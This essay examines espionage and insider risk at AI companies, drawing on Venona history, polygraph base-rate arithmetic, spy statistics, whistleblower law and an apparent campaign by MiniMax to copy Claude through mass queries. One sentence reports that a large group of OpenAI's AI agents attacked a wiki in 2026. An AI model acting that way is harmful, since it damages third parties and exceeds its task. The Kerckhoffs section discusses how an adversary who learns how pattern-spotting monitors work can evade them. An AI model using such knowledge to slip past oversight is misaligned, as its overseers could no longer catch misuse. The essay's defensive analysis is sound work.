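If someone on Anthropic's detection team had told MiniMax that Anthropic was watching, which nobody has alleged, Anthropic might have lost both its view of the campaign and the evidence of who was running it. MiniMax could redirect millions of requests in a day, so it could presumably have changed its behaviour just as fast.

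The damage would probably have been smaller than in 1948. Moscow controlled its own ciphers and could replace them, but a copier has to use a service that Anthropic controls. Anthropic can ask for better proof of identity or limit what an account may do. A copier also needs many answers, and it can't hide all of that demand however much it knows about the monitoring.

A warning helps more when it is detailed. Weisband could tell Moscow which systems to replace. *Venona* (Benson and Warner, 1996), a collection of documents from the project, describes a vaguer warning from Lauchlin Currie, an aide to President Roosevelt. In about the spring of 1944, Currie apparently told Soviet contacts that the Americans were about to break a Soviet code. The tip was probably too general to alarm Soviet cipher experts, though it may have worried their superiors. On 1 May Soviet intelligence changed how its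 clerks marked the starting point of a message in the pad. The change appears to have been cosmetic, and it made the codebreakers' work easier. They solved the new marker that November, the breakthrough that eventually made the telegrams readable. If Currie's tip caused the change, Moscow would have done better without the tip.

Anthropic also warned the copiers by publishing its report. It named the general kinds of evidence it had used but left out the specifics, and it evidently thought the publicity was worth the risk because it wanted other companies and governments to act. It is sharing technical indicators with rival developers, cloud providers and the authorities. That should help them recognise the same groups, but it also increases the number of people who could leak the indicators. Arlington Hall took a similar risk when it shared Venona with the British, and Philby was one of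 the British officers who read the translations.

### Kerckhoffs's principle

Many security engineers would object that a good safeguard should not depend on such secrets. In 1883 the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy captured a full description of it. Only the key should need to be secret, because a key is small and easy to change. Engineers now apply this idea well beyond ciphers. A method that many people work with will eventually leak, so its designers should plan for that. Publishing a design also lets outsiders find its flaws. By this standard, a safety team has built its monitoring badly if one employee can ruin it by revealing how it works.

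Soviet ciphers followed the principle. In June 1941 Finnish troops found scorched codebooks in the Soviet consulate at Petsamo, and later that year an agent in Berlin told Moscow that the Germans were trying to exploit one of them. Moscow kept the codebook in use until late 1943. Benson and Warner don't treat this as carelessness, because the messages' security depended on the one-time pads, which were the keys. The design was sound, but the messages became readable because the factory had duplicated the pads.

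Some of an AI company's safeguards can meet the same test.

| Safeguard | If an attacker knows the design | What has to stay secret |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypted storage for weights | Still works | The key |
| A cap on outgoing data | Still works | Nothing |
| Identity checks on customers | Still work, unless the attacker can forge or borrow an identity | Nothing |
| Human review of randomly chosen conversations | Still works | Which conversations the reviewers will pick next |
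| Training a model to refuse | Works until somebody finds a gap | Gaps the company has not closed |
| Software that looks for suspicious patterns | May fail | The patterns |

Pattern-spotting software is the hard case because, like codebreaking, it exploits something the adversary does by mistake or out of convenience, and an adversary who learns of it can stop. Kerckhoffs was writing for people who protect their own messages rather than for codebreakers.

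A company can still move its detection methods closer to the ideal by looking for things a misuser cannot avoid doing, such as asking for very large numbers of answers. It can also change its thresholds regularly, as a cipher clerk changes keys, so that a leak goes out of date. This would work well against someone who has left, but less well against someone like Weisband, who stayed for more than five years and could have reported each change.

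The principle is therefore a good reason to rely on pattern-spotting as little as possible, but it doesn't show that a company could do without it. Anthropic seems to have reached a similar view. It is building better detection, but it has also tightened identity checks on the kinds of accounts that copiers used most and is working on making Claude's answers less useful for copying. Whatever has to stay secret should then be known to few people, which means keeping it in compartments.

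### Walled-off projects

OpenAI calls its version "information tenting". The Decoder, summarising a 2025 Financial Times report, says that employees can work only on projects they are specifically cleared for. While OpenAI was developing o1, a model codenamed Strawberry, people on the project could discuss it only with colleagues who also had access. The company also uses biometric checks and keeps internal systems offline unless a connection is explicitly approved.

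Some AI labs now compartmentalize their offices as well as their information. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) relays a newer Financial Times report that OpenAI has closed off parts of its buildings with "tented spaces" and turnstiles, and put private and public meeting rooms in separate areas with different rules. Meta has gone further and given its Superintelligence Lab a building in Menlo Park that other staff cannot enter, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit.

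These descriptions come mostly from unnamed people, and they are hard to reconcile with what five people told Reuters, that almost everyone who wrote code at OpenAI had access to its code repository. Both accounts could be accurate if the company walled off its newest projects and left older work in the shared repository. In AsiaOne's version of the Reuters story, OpenAI said it has since restricted access to sensitive work, and one of the five agreed.

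City AM's *OpenAI's security crackdown signals new AI battle* reports that tenting has frustrated some teams, slowed collaboration, and separated even senior staff from one another. Under tenting, people must be formally "read in", an intelligence-agency term, before they can discuss a project. Nobody has published a measure of the delay. A company can decide for itself how much delay to accept in return for security. The harm a wall does is harder to judge when the people outside it don't know what they are missing, and Venona is a well-documented example.

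### Who knew about Venona

Carter Clarke, the Army intelligence officer who controlled access to the translations in the late 1940s, had started the project. Haynes and Klehr (2017) write in *Venona* that he did so in 1943 because he distrusted Stalin and feared the Soviet Union would make a separate peace with Germany. Clarke was just as careful about whom he trusted in Washington.

| Date | Who learned of the work |
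|---|---|
| December 1946 | Weisband saw Gardner's worksheet |
| September 1947 | Clarke told the FBI's liaison officer that the Army was reading Soviet intelligence telegrams |
| 1948 | A few CIA officers saw Gardner's early reports |
| Early 1949 | Their joint office with the Army and Navy asked for more reports, and Clarke apparently told his staff to send nothing |
| October 1949 | Philby arrived in Washington and began to receive translations regularly |
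| 18 August 1952 | The CIA's William Harvey was formally admitted |

Sources differ slightly on the last date. The NSA brochure dates the CIA's official briefing to 1953, the year Benson says its analysts began to contribute. On either date, a Soviet agent had read the translations for more than a year and a half and left Washington before the CIA had proper access.

Clarke had reason to be cautious. The CIA was the closest successor to the Office of Strategic Services (OSS), the wartime intelligence agency, and the telegrams showed that Soviet agents had worked in the OSS. But this also gave the CIA a strong reason to read the telegrams. Benson records that Army codebreakers turned down its requests for messages that might concern those agents. Benson and Warner think the project lost opportunities because it was so understaffed and tightly compartmented. For several years a single FBI agent,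 Robert Lamphere, handled most of the liaison with Gardner.

Historians disagree about whether President Truman knew. In 1996 Benson and Warner found no definitive evidence that anyone had briefed him. Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan, who was leading a commission on government secrecy, then asked the FBI to search its files, and it found a memorandum of 18 October 1949 describing an argument between Clarke and his superior, Admiral Earl Stone. According to CIA's *Did Truman Know about Venona?* (2000), Stone wanted to tell Truman and the CIA's director, Roscoe Hillenkoetter, but Clarke "vehemently disagreed". General Omar Bradley, the country's most senior military officer, sided with Clarke and said he would take personal responsibility for advising the president if the contents demanded it. Washington Examiner's *The Origins of McCarthyism* quotes more of the memorandum, which says Bradley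 also wanted to keep Hillenkoetter from finding out. Moynihan concluded that Truman never learned of the project.

Steven Aftergood, who studied government secrecy at the Federation of American Scientists, thought this conclusion was premature. He found other FBI papers showing that on 17 October 1950 the Bureau sent Sidney Souers, Truman's chief intelligence adviser, a "carefully paraphrased" statement that Harry Dexter White, a former senior Treasury official, had been a Soviet spy. The identification came from Venona.

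Michael Warner, by then the CIA's deputy historian, answered that the paraphrase would have concealed the codebreaking and that nobody has found a copy of the paraphrase. He also doubted that Souers passed it on. Truman was occupied that autumn with Korea and a bad election, and on 1 November two gunmen attacked the house where he was staying. Warner's reading seems more likely, but the documents that could settle the question are missing. Even if Souers did mention White, Truman might have taken it for another of the FBI's unproven allegations, which he had been ignoring since 1945.

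Truman's ignorance of Venona mattered, though less at first than people sometimes suggest. In August 1948 he called the public accusations against White and the former diplomat Alger Hiss a "red herring". He could not have learned otherwise from Venona then, because the FBI did not match the two men to their covernames until about 1950. He could have after that, but in his 1956 memoirs he still wrote that the country had been "almost totally free" of wartime espionage. Even some experienced intelligence officers who had not seen the translations regarded the spy cases as hysteria, and Benson and Warner think this led them to underestimate Soviet espionage.

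Secrecy still had some purpose after Moscow knew of the project. Philby lost his access when London recalled him in mid-1951, and Moscow could no longer follow which covernames the analysts were close to solving. That was a reason to keep the latest identifications from people who might warn a suspect, but not to keep the whole project from the president.

### A safety team outside the tent

At an AI company, a safety team can end up in the CIA's position. If it doesn't know that a project exists, it cannot ask for the model, and if it sees only the finished model, it may not learn how the developers trained it or what went wrong during training. The people working on the project then have to judge the danger of their own work. Like Bradley, they may sincerely intend to speak up if what they find is serious enough, but they also decide whether it is.

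A company can reduce this problem without opening every project to everyone. It could require every tent to include a safety reviewer from the start. Testers could query an unreleased model through the kind of restricted interface that RAND recommends for weights, without ever holding a copy. The people who write the rules for detecting misuse could have their own small compartment, since a colleague who tests models for dangerous biology doesn't need to know which accounts the monitors have flagged.

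Someone still has to see across the walls, and that person becomes a valuable target, as Pelton was after writing his survey of Soviet signals. It is probably best to have very few such people and to vet them more strictly than anyone else. OpenAI has at least the outline of such an arrangement. In 2024 it created a Safety and Security Committee whose members included Paul Nakasone, a former director of NSA, according to The Star's *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024). But a board committee can only judge the information it receives, so it needs staff inside the projects.

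Internal secrecy can also hide embarrassing failures. In 2026 a large group of OpenAI's AI agents attacked a wiki, and the company confirmed this only after Reuters reported it. Fortune (2026) says unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that any of its lawyers had pressured employees, but this does not fully address the complaint, which was about executives. The employees' account is unproven. If it is right, OpenAI was using secrecy to keep a safety failure from the public rather than to guard against foreign spies.

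### Espionage and dissent

An employee who tells a regulator about a dangerous model and one who tells a foreign government about the same model may set off the same alarms, because both opened sensitive files and contacted an outsider. They differ in whom they told, how much they disclosed and why, but logs record little of this. The case of two OpenAI researchers shows how hard it can be to tell a leak from a disagreement.

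Early in 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and took details of its technology. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI told its staff in April but not the public or the FBI, because it did not think the hacker worked for a foreign government. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who joined OpenAI's safety staff later that year, wrote the board a memo arguing that the company's security was too weak to stop foreign spies.

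In April 2024 OpenAI dismissed Aschenbrenner and another researcher who had worked on safety, Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information. Aschenbrenner, who has given the fuller public account, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in June 2024 that the supposed leak was a document about preparing for advanced AI. He said he had removed anything sensitive and shared it with three outside researchers for comment. OpenAI objected to a line about its planning timeline. According to Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board*, he replied that the company had already published that timeline. He also said that before his dismissal a lawyer had asked him about his views on AI progress and security, and whether he and his team were loyal to the company.

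OpenAI spokeswoman Liz Bourgeois said, in a statement quoted by Cyber Daily, that Aschenbrenner's security concerns "did not lead to his separation" and that the company had dealt with the 2023 breach and told the board about it before he joined. Aschenbrenner told Patel that OpenAI had explicitly named the memo as the reason it dismissed him instead of giving him a warning. Outsiders cannot settle this without seeing the document and the company's records. Even on OpenAI's version, sharing a draft with three researchers is far from espionage. Questions about loyalty and opinions are a poor way to investigate a leak, and other employees learn from them that raising a security concern may make them suspects.

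Two months later, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024). They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws mostly cover illegal acts, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. They asked companies to drop agreements that forbid criticism over risk, and to set up an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert body. They accepted that companies have trade secrets to protect, and defended going public only where no adequate channel existed.

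California's SB 53 adopted part of this. It protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, so it mainly covers safety teams. They may report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with power to investigate. They need reasonable cause to believe that the developer has violated the law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. The law defines such a risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to each person who uses it.

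SB 53 would probably protect a memo like Aschenbrenner's if the lapses it described broke the company's published security commitments. It would not protect an employee who sent a document to outside researchers or a newspaper. That limit seems reasonable for employees who know how misuse detection works, because a regulator can act on a warning without publishing the method. But it works only if the regulator has people who can understand the warning, and if employees worried about harms with fewer than 50 casualties can report them somewhere else.

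Some safety staff have quit instead. In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #81* (2026). By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit, calling the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and slows down when it needs to, according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026).

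Nothing in these reports suggests that either man revealed a detection method or any other technical secret. They criticised their employers publicly under their own names, which a spy would be unlikely to do. Their departures still create an ordinary security problem, because former employees know how the monitoring worked when they left. The company could solve much of this problem by changing the monitoring thresholds after anyone leaves, whatever that person thinks of its safety record.

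## Vetting and monitoring staff: how often it finds a spy

A spy who stays is harder to deal with than an employee who has left, because the company has to find the spy among staff who are almost all loyal. In a company with thousands of staff, even a test that rarely flags a loyal person will flag many of them, and these false alarms can easily outnumber the spies. Statisticians call this the base-rate problem, where the base rate is the share of spies in the group before testing.

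### Ten spies among 10,000 employees

Bayes' rule gives the probability that a person who fails a test is a spy:

P(spy | fails) = P(fails | spy) × P(spy) ÷ P(fails)

The vertical bar means "given that", so P(fails | spy) is the share of spies who fail. P(fails) is the share of all staff who fail, and equals P(fails | spy) × P(spy) + P(fails | loyal) × P(loyal).

*The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a National Research Council review of lie detectors for screening staff, gives an example of 10,000 government employees, ten of whom are spies. The committee of scientists assumed the polygraph had an accuracy of 0.90, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, but thought real screening would do worse. An examiner can set the threshold for failing low, so that most spies fail, or high, so that few loyal people do.

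| Threshold | Spies who fail | Loyal employees who fail | Spies who pass | Chance that someone who fails is a spy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 8 | 1,598 | 2 | 1 in 201 |
| Strict | 2 | 39 | 8 | about 1 in 20 |

At the sensitive threshold, 80 percent of the spies fail and so do 16 percent of the loyal employees. If one employee in 1,000 is a spy, Bayes' rule implies that only about half of one percent of those who fail are spies (0.8 × 0.001 ÷ (0.8 × 0.001 + 0.16 × 0.999)). The strict threshold passes nearly all the loyal staff, but also eight of the ten spies. The committee called the choice between these thresholds unacceptable for the Energy Department, which runs the American nuclear weapons laboratories.

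The committee's accuracy figure was generous for staff screening, because all 57 studies behind it asked people about a specific event, usually a mock crime. A screening examiner has to ask much vaguer questions, such as whether the employee has ever revealed classified information to an unauthorised person, and an honest employee may not be sure of the answer. Spies can also practise for the test. In 1985 Cuban intelligence gave polygraph training to two American agents, Ana Montes and Marta Velazquez, according to Herbig's 2017 study for the Pentagon, *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans*.

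The polygraph did help catch Harold Nicholson, a CIA officer who began selling secrets to Russia in June 1994. He did not pass a routine test in October 1995, so investigators looked into his travel and finances and arrested him thirteen months later. The committee would accept a failed test only as a reason to investigate further, not as grounds for punishment. It also thought the polygraph might deter some people and draw admissions from others, whether or not it detects lies.

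### Five spies among 5,000 staff

Security advisers have suggested that AI companies check employees' finances and social lives and even give them polygraph tests, according to Huxiu's *年薪百万，硅谷大厂急招反内鬼专家* (2026). American law has barred most private employers from routine polygraph screening since 1988, though it allows some tests in investigations of a specific theft. But the same calculation applies to any imperfect test, including software that scores employees' behaviour.

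The table applies the committee's error rates to a hypothetical AI company with 5,000 staff and five spies. Nobody knows the true number of spies at any company, so five is an assumption, chosen to match the committee's base rate of one in a thousand. The fractions are averages over many such companies.

| What the company does | Spies flagged, out of 5 | Loyal staff flagged | Chance that a flagged person is a spy |
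|---|---|---|---|
| One sensitive test for everyone | 4 | 799 | 1 in 201 |
| One strict test for everyone | 1 | 20 | about 1 in 20 |
| A second, independent sensitive test for those who fail the first | 3.2 | 128 | 1 in 41 |
| Two sensitive tests, flagging anyone who fails either | 4.8 | 1,470 | 1 in 307 |
| One sensitive test for 500 staff with the most access, if all the spies are among them | 4 | 79 | 1 in 21 |
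| Two independent tests for the same 500 | 3.2 | 13 | 1 in 5 |

The second test clears 671 loyal people, but it also clears, on average, more than half a spy. A company more worried about missing a spy could investigate everyone who failed either test, but it would then suspect nearly a third of its staff.

These figures depend on the two tests being independent, meaning they go wrong for different reasons. An anxious person who fails one polygraph will probably fail another. If everyone who failed the first test also failed the second, the second would clear nobody. Doctors often follow a crude screening test with a more accurate one, but the National Research Council committee found no such follow-up for the polygraph, and no serious research on combining it with other kinds of screening.

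Testing fewer people helps more than testing everyone twice. The Energy Department seems to have drawn that lesson. It cut its polygraph programme from more than 20,000 employees to between 2,000 and 2,500, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*. This helps only if the spies are in the smaller group, or if people outside it can't reach the secrets. Weisband, for example, wouldn't have been on a list of Venona staff. Compartments therefore make vetting work better by reducing the number of people a company has to examine closely.

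### Americans who spied, 1947 to 2015

Even a test that made no errors could miss future spies, because most known American spies probably had nothing to hide when their employers hired them.

Herbig counted 209 Americans who began spying, or tried to, between 1947 and 2015. She included traditional spies such as Pelton, leakers such as Snowden, and people who broke export laws.

| Began spying | People | Volunteered | Recruited | Had money as a motive |
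|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1947–1979 | 68 | 34 | 33 | 41% |
| 1980–1989 | 74 | 47 | 27 | 45% |
| 1990–2015 | 67 | 39 | 27 | 28% |

120 people volunteered and 87 were recruited, while two cases are unclear. Foreign intelligence services recruited 57 of the 87, and family or friends recruited the other 30. Many volunteers of the 1980s were young servicemen who wanted money and were caught quickly.

Money remained the most common motive after 1990, but 68 percent of the post-1990 spies received no payment. Divided loyalties came second, at 22 percent. Disgruntlement and ingratiation, the wish to please someone, were about tied for third. Fischer's *Espionage by the Numbers* gives an older count of 148 people, which allows several motives for each and separates volunteers from recruits. Disgruntlement or revenge was a motive for 36 percent of the volunteers but only 17 percent of those recruited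 by foreign services. Coercion was a motive for a fifth of the foreign services' recruits and none of the volunteers.

Very few of these people were penetration agents. *Espionage Against the United States by American Citizens 1947-2001* (Herbig and Wiskoff, 2002), an earlier Pentagon study of 150 spies, concluded that very few people apply for access to secrets intending to betray them. Herbig's later study describes three people who had at least agreed to spy for Cuba before they got their main government posts. Velazquez became an agent as a graduate student in 1983 and recruited Montes, who became the Defense Intelligence Agency's top analyst on Cuba. Kendall Myers, a teacher, became involved with Cuban intelligence in the late 1970s. His handlers told him to find a job with access to secrets, and he eventually became a State Department analyst with a top-secret clearance.

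Montes reported to Cuba for 17 years, and Myers and his wife Gwendolyn spied for about 30. By comparison, only 18 percent of people who began spying after 1990 lasted at least five years. Penetration agents may therefore cause a good deal of the damage even if they are rare.

These figures cover only spies who were caught or publicly identified, and Herbig says there are undoubtedly others. The others probably differ from the known ones, because some kinds of spy are easier to catch. Fischer found that the authorities stopped almost 40 percent of volunteers before they passed anything on, but only 7 percent of recruits. The FBI watches embassies where volunteers are likely to turn up, and its agents sometimes pose as foreign buyers. An agent chosen and trained by a professional service avoids those traps. The true share of recruits, and of penetration agents, is therefore probably higher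 than in Herbig's table.

A count that starts in 1947 also leaves out most of Weisband's generation of spies. Herbig and Wiskoff estimate that several hundred Americans spied for the Soviet Union during the Second World War, when Moscow was recruiting hard and many of its agents believed in communism. If several governments are now trying to get people into a handful of AI companies, the mix of spies there may be closer to that of wartime Washington than to that of the Pentagon in 1985.

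### Checks at hiring and checks afterwards

Herbig and Wiskoff recommended spending more on reassessing people who already have access, since so few arrive intending to spy. Their figures support this, but the government's reassessments also had a poor record. At least six Americans passed one and kept their clearances while spying. Repeating the hiring interview every few years still relies on what the person admits.

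Security officers could instead look for signs of trouble. A quarter of the 150 spies had gone through a personal crisis, such as a divorce or a death, in the months before they began, and 80 percent had shown at least one kind of behaviour that counts against a person in a clearance review. But loyal people also get divorced or fall into debt. Suppose that 5 percent of loyal staff have had a crisis in recent months. In the company of 5,000, a search for such crises would flag about 250 loyal people and at most one spy. Pelton's bankruptcy looks like an obvious warning mainly because we know what he did next. A sensible employer would treat such a crisis as a reason to offer help, which might also stop somebody from becoming a spy.

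Monitoring what people do on company systems also has a base-rate problem. If software wrongly flags one loyal employee in a thousand each working day, a company of 5,000 gets five false alarms a day, or about 1,250 a year. But an analyst can check an alarm by looking at which files the employee copied, where the files went, and whether the work required it. The polygraph has no accurate follow-up test like this. Google exposed Ding once it made such checks.

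Monitoring therefore works better than vetting against employees who become spies after they are hired, if they need to take files. It finds little if the spy does what Montes did and reports only what the job requires her to read. Vetting is one of the few defences against someone like that, and Weisband's missed signs suggest it has to happen before the person settles in and makes friends. It makes sense to vet thoroughly for the few posts where a person will learn secrets they can memorise, and to rely on logs for everybody else.

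### Insider-risk teams at AI companies

AI companies have been hiring people to do this work. *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence* (Ma, 2026) gives counts that Reuters compiled from the workforce data firm Revelio Labs. Anthropic hired nine people for counterintelligence work in 2024, 14 in 2025 and 33 in 2026 by mid-November. OpenAI hired nine in 2025 and 22 in 2026, and the chip maker Nvidia hired 16 in 2026. Most of the jobs pay between $200,000 and $500,000. Christopher Falkenberg, a former Secret Service agent who runs a security firm, said that companies want more experienced people than are available.

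Many of the recruits come from government. In August 2025 OpenAI appointed Aristedes Mahairas, who had spent almost 24 years at the FBI, as its head of corporate security, and it has also hired from the CIA, according to Constantin. Anthropic has recruited from the intelligence agencies for "internal risk" roles, which involve monitoring its own staff. Its national security advisory council includes David Cohen, a former CIA deputy director, and Dave Luber, a former head of cybersecurity at NSA.

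According to Huxiu, OpenAI has advertised for a senior investigator with at least eight years' experience and a US government security clearance. In early 2024, it asked for only three years' experience for a similar job. The investigator will piece together evidence from system logs, door records, seized devices, public sources and interviews, and may run a case for months. The tools include software that gathers security logs in one place, software that detects sensitive data leaving the company, and software that flags departures from each employee's normal behaviour.

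Such a team can put an employee's logs, travel and outside business together, which Google failed to do with Ding. But hiring figures don't show how well these teams work. The companies don't publish how many employees their teams have investigated or how many turned out to be innocent, so outsiders can't tell whether the teams work better than a sensitive polygraph.

Huxiu reports that the teams also have no veto over executives, and relays an estimate that about 90 percent of companies ignore the risk of a spy getting close to an executive. In November 2026 Jensen Huang lost his post as Nvidia's chief executive after admitting an affair with a woman who US officials believe was working for Chinese intelligence. China denies any espionage, and Nvidia's board doesn't think anyone compromised company secrets. Eric O'Neill, a former FBI counterintelligence operative, told Fortune that by the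 time a security officer raises concerns, the executive may be too attached to listen.

Companies also face deception from job applicants. In the filing for its stock-market listing, Anthropic said it had been the target of "individuals seeking employment under false identities" and expected more of them. It added that states and competitors could pressure staff after they join, so it is planning both for people who join as spies and for employees who become spies later.

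The rarity of spies is less of a problem for identity checks than for any other part of vetting. Anthropic says applicants with false identities already exist, so they are probably more common than spies on the payroll. An employer can also test an applicant's identity directly, by meeting them in person, calling their university and talking to former colleagues whom the applicant did not suggest. Few honest people fail those checks. Some who do will be ordinary fraudsters, but a company would not want to hire them either. The checks would not have caught Weisband, who used his own name.

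### Screening by nationality

Some people would go further and keep certain nationalities, or all foreigners, away from the most sensitive work, and some evidence supports them. In Herbig and Wiskoff's study, 17 percent of the spies were naturalised citizens, at a time when such citizens were 3.8 percent of the population. Foreign services had recruited 46 percent of the naturalised spies, compared with 17 percent of the native-born. A government can threaten an employee's relatives who live under its rule, and loyal people can give in. The Army preferred native-born codebreakers, and enforcing that preference would have kept Weisband out.

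Nationality is a weak test, though. If naturalised citizens made up 3.8 percent of the staff and 17 percent of the spies in the earlier example of 10,000 employees with ten spies, excluding all of them would turn away 380 people and remove one or two spies. The strict polygraph, which the scientists thought inadequate, found two spies by flagging 41 people. The native-born share of spies has since fallen, but it was still 65 percent in a later update that Secrecy News (2008) reported, apparently for the most recent group.

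The figures cover only American citizens, so they cannot measure the risk from foreign nationals such as Ding. They may overstate the risk from immigrants if investigators watch immigrants more closely and so catch a larger share of the spies among them. Fischer found that 39 percent of the spies had foreign relatives, a higher share than among cleared staff in general. But in most cases the relative played no part in the recruitment, and most of the relatives lived in or came from friendly countries.

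An AI company that hired only native-born Americans would lose a large part of its field, and some of the people it turned away would go to work for its rivals abroad. The think tank MacroPolo looked at researchers with papers at the 2022 meeting of NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Among the strongest of those working in the United States, fewer than four in ten had taken their first degree there, and about as many had taken it in China, though a first degree is only a rough guide to where someone was born. American law also forbids private employers to reject people for their national origin, with some exceptions for national security.

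Suspicion based on nationality has already harmed innocent people. From 2018 to 2022 the Justice Department ran the China Initiative, a programme against Chinese economic espionage. It won some sound convictions, including that of Xu Yanjun, a Chinese intelligence officer who had tried to steal aircraft-engine technology. But prosecutors also charged academics with hiding Chinese ties in their paperwork. They charged Gang Chen, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, in January 2021 and dropped the case a year later. A judge acquitted Anming Hu of the University of Tennessee after a jury failed to reach a verdict. Matthew Olsen, the official who ended the programme, said he had seen no evidence that prosecutors acted out of bias, but that grouping the cases by country had made it look that way. Scientists who expect such treatment have good reason not to tell a security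 officer when a foreign official approaches them, so the officer loses a valuable warning.

A company can address the real risk, pressure from a foreign government, without using nationality as a proxy. It can ask everyone in a sensitive post about outside businesses, foreign payments, unreported travel and relatives whom a government could threaten, and offer help to people who report an approach. Martin, Mitchell, Pelton, Snowden and Kendall Myers were all born in the United States. Myers would have passed any test of nationality, but if asked about unreported travel he would have had to lie about his illegal trips to Cuba.
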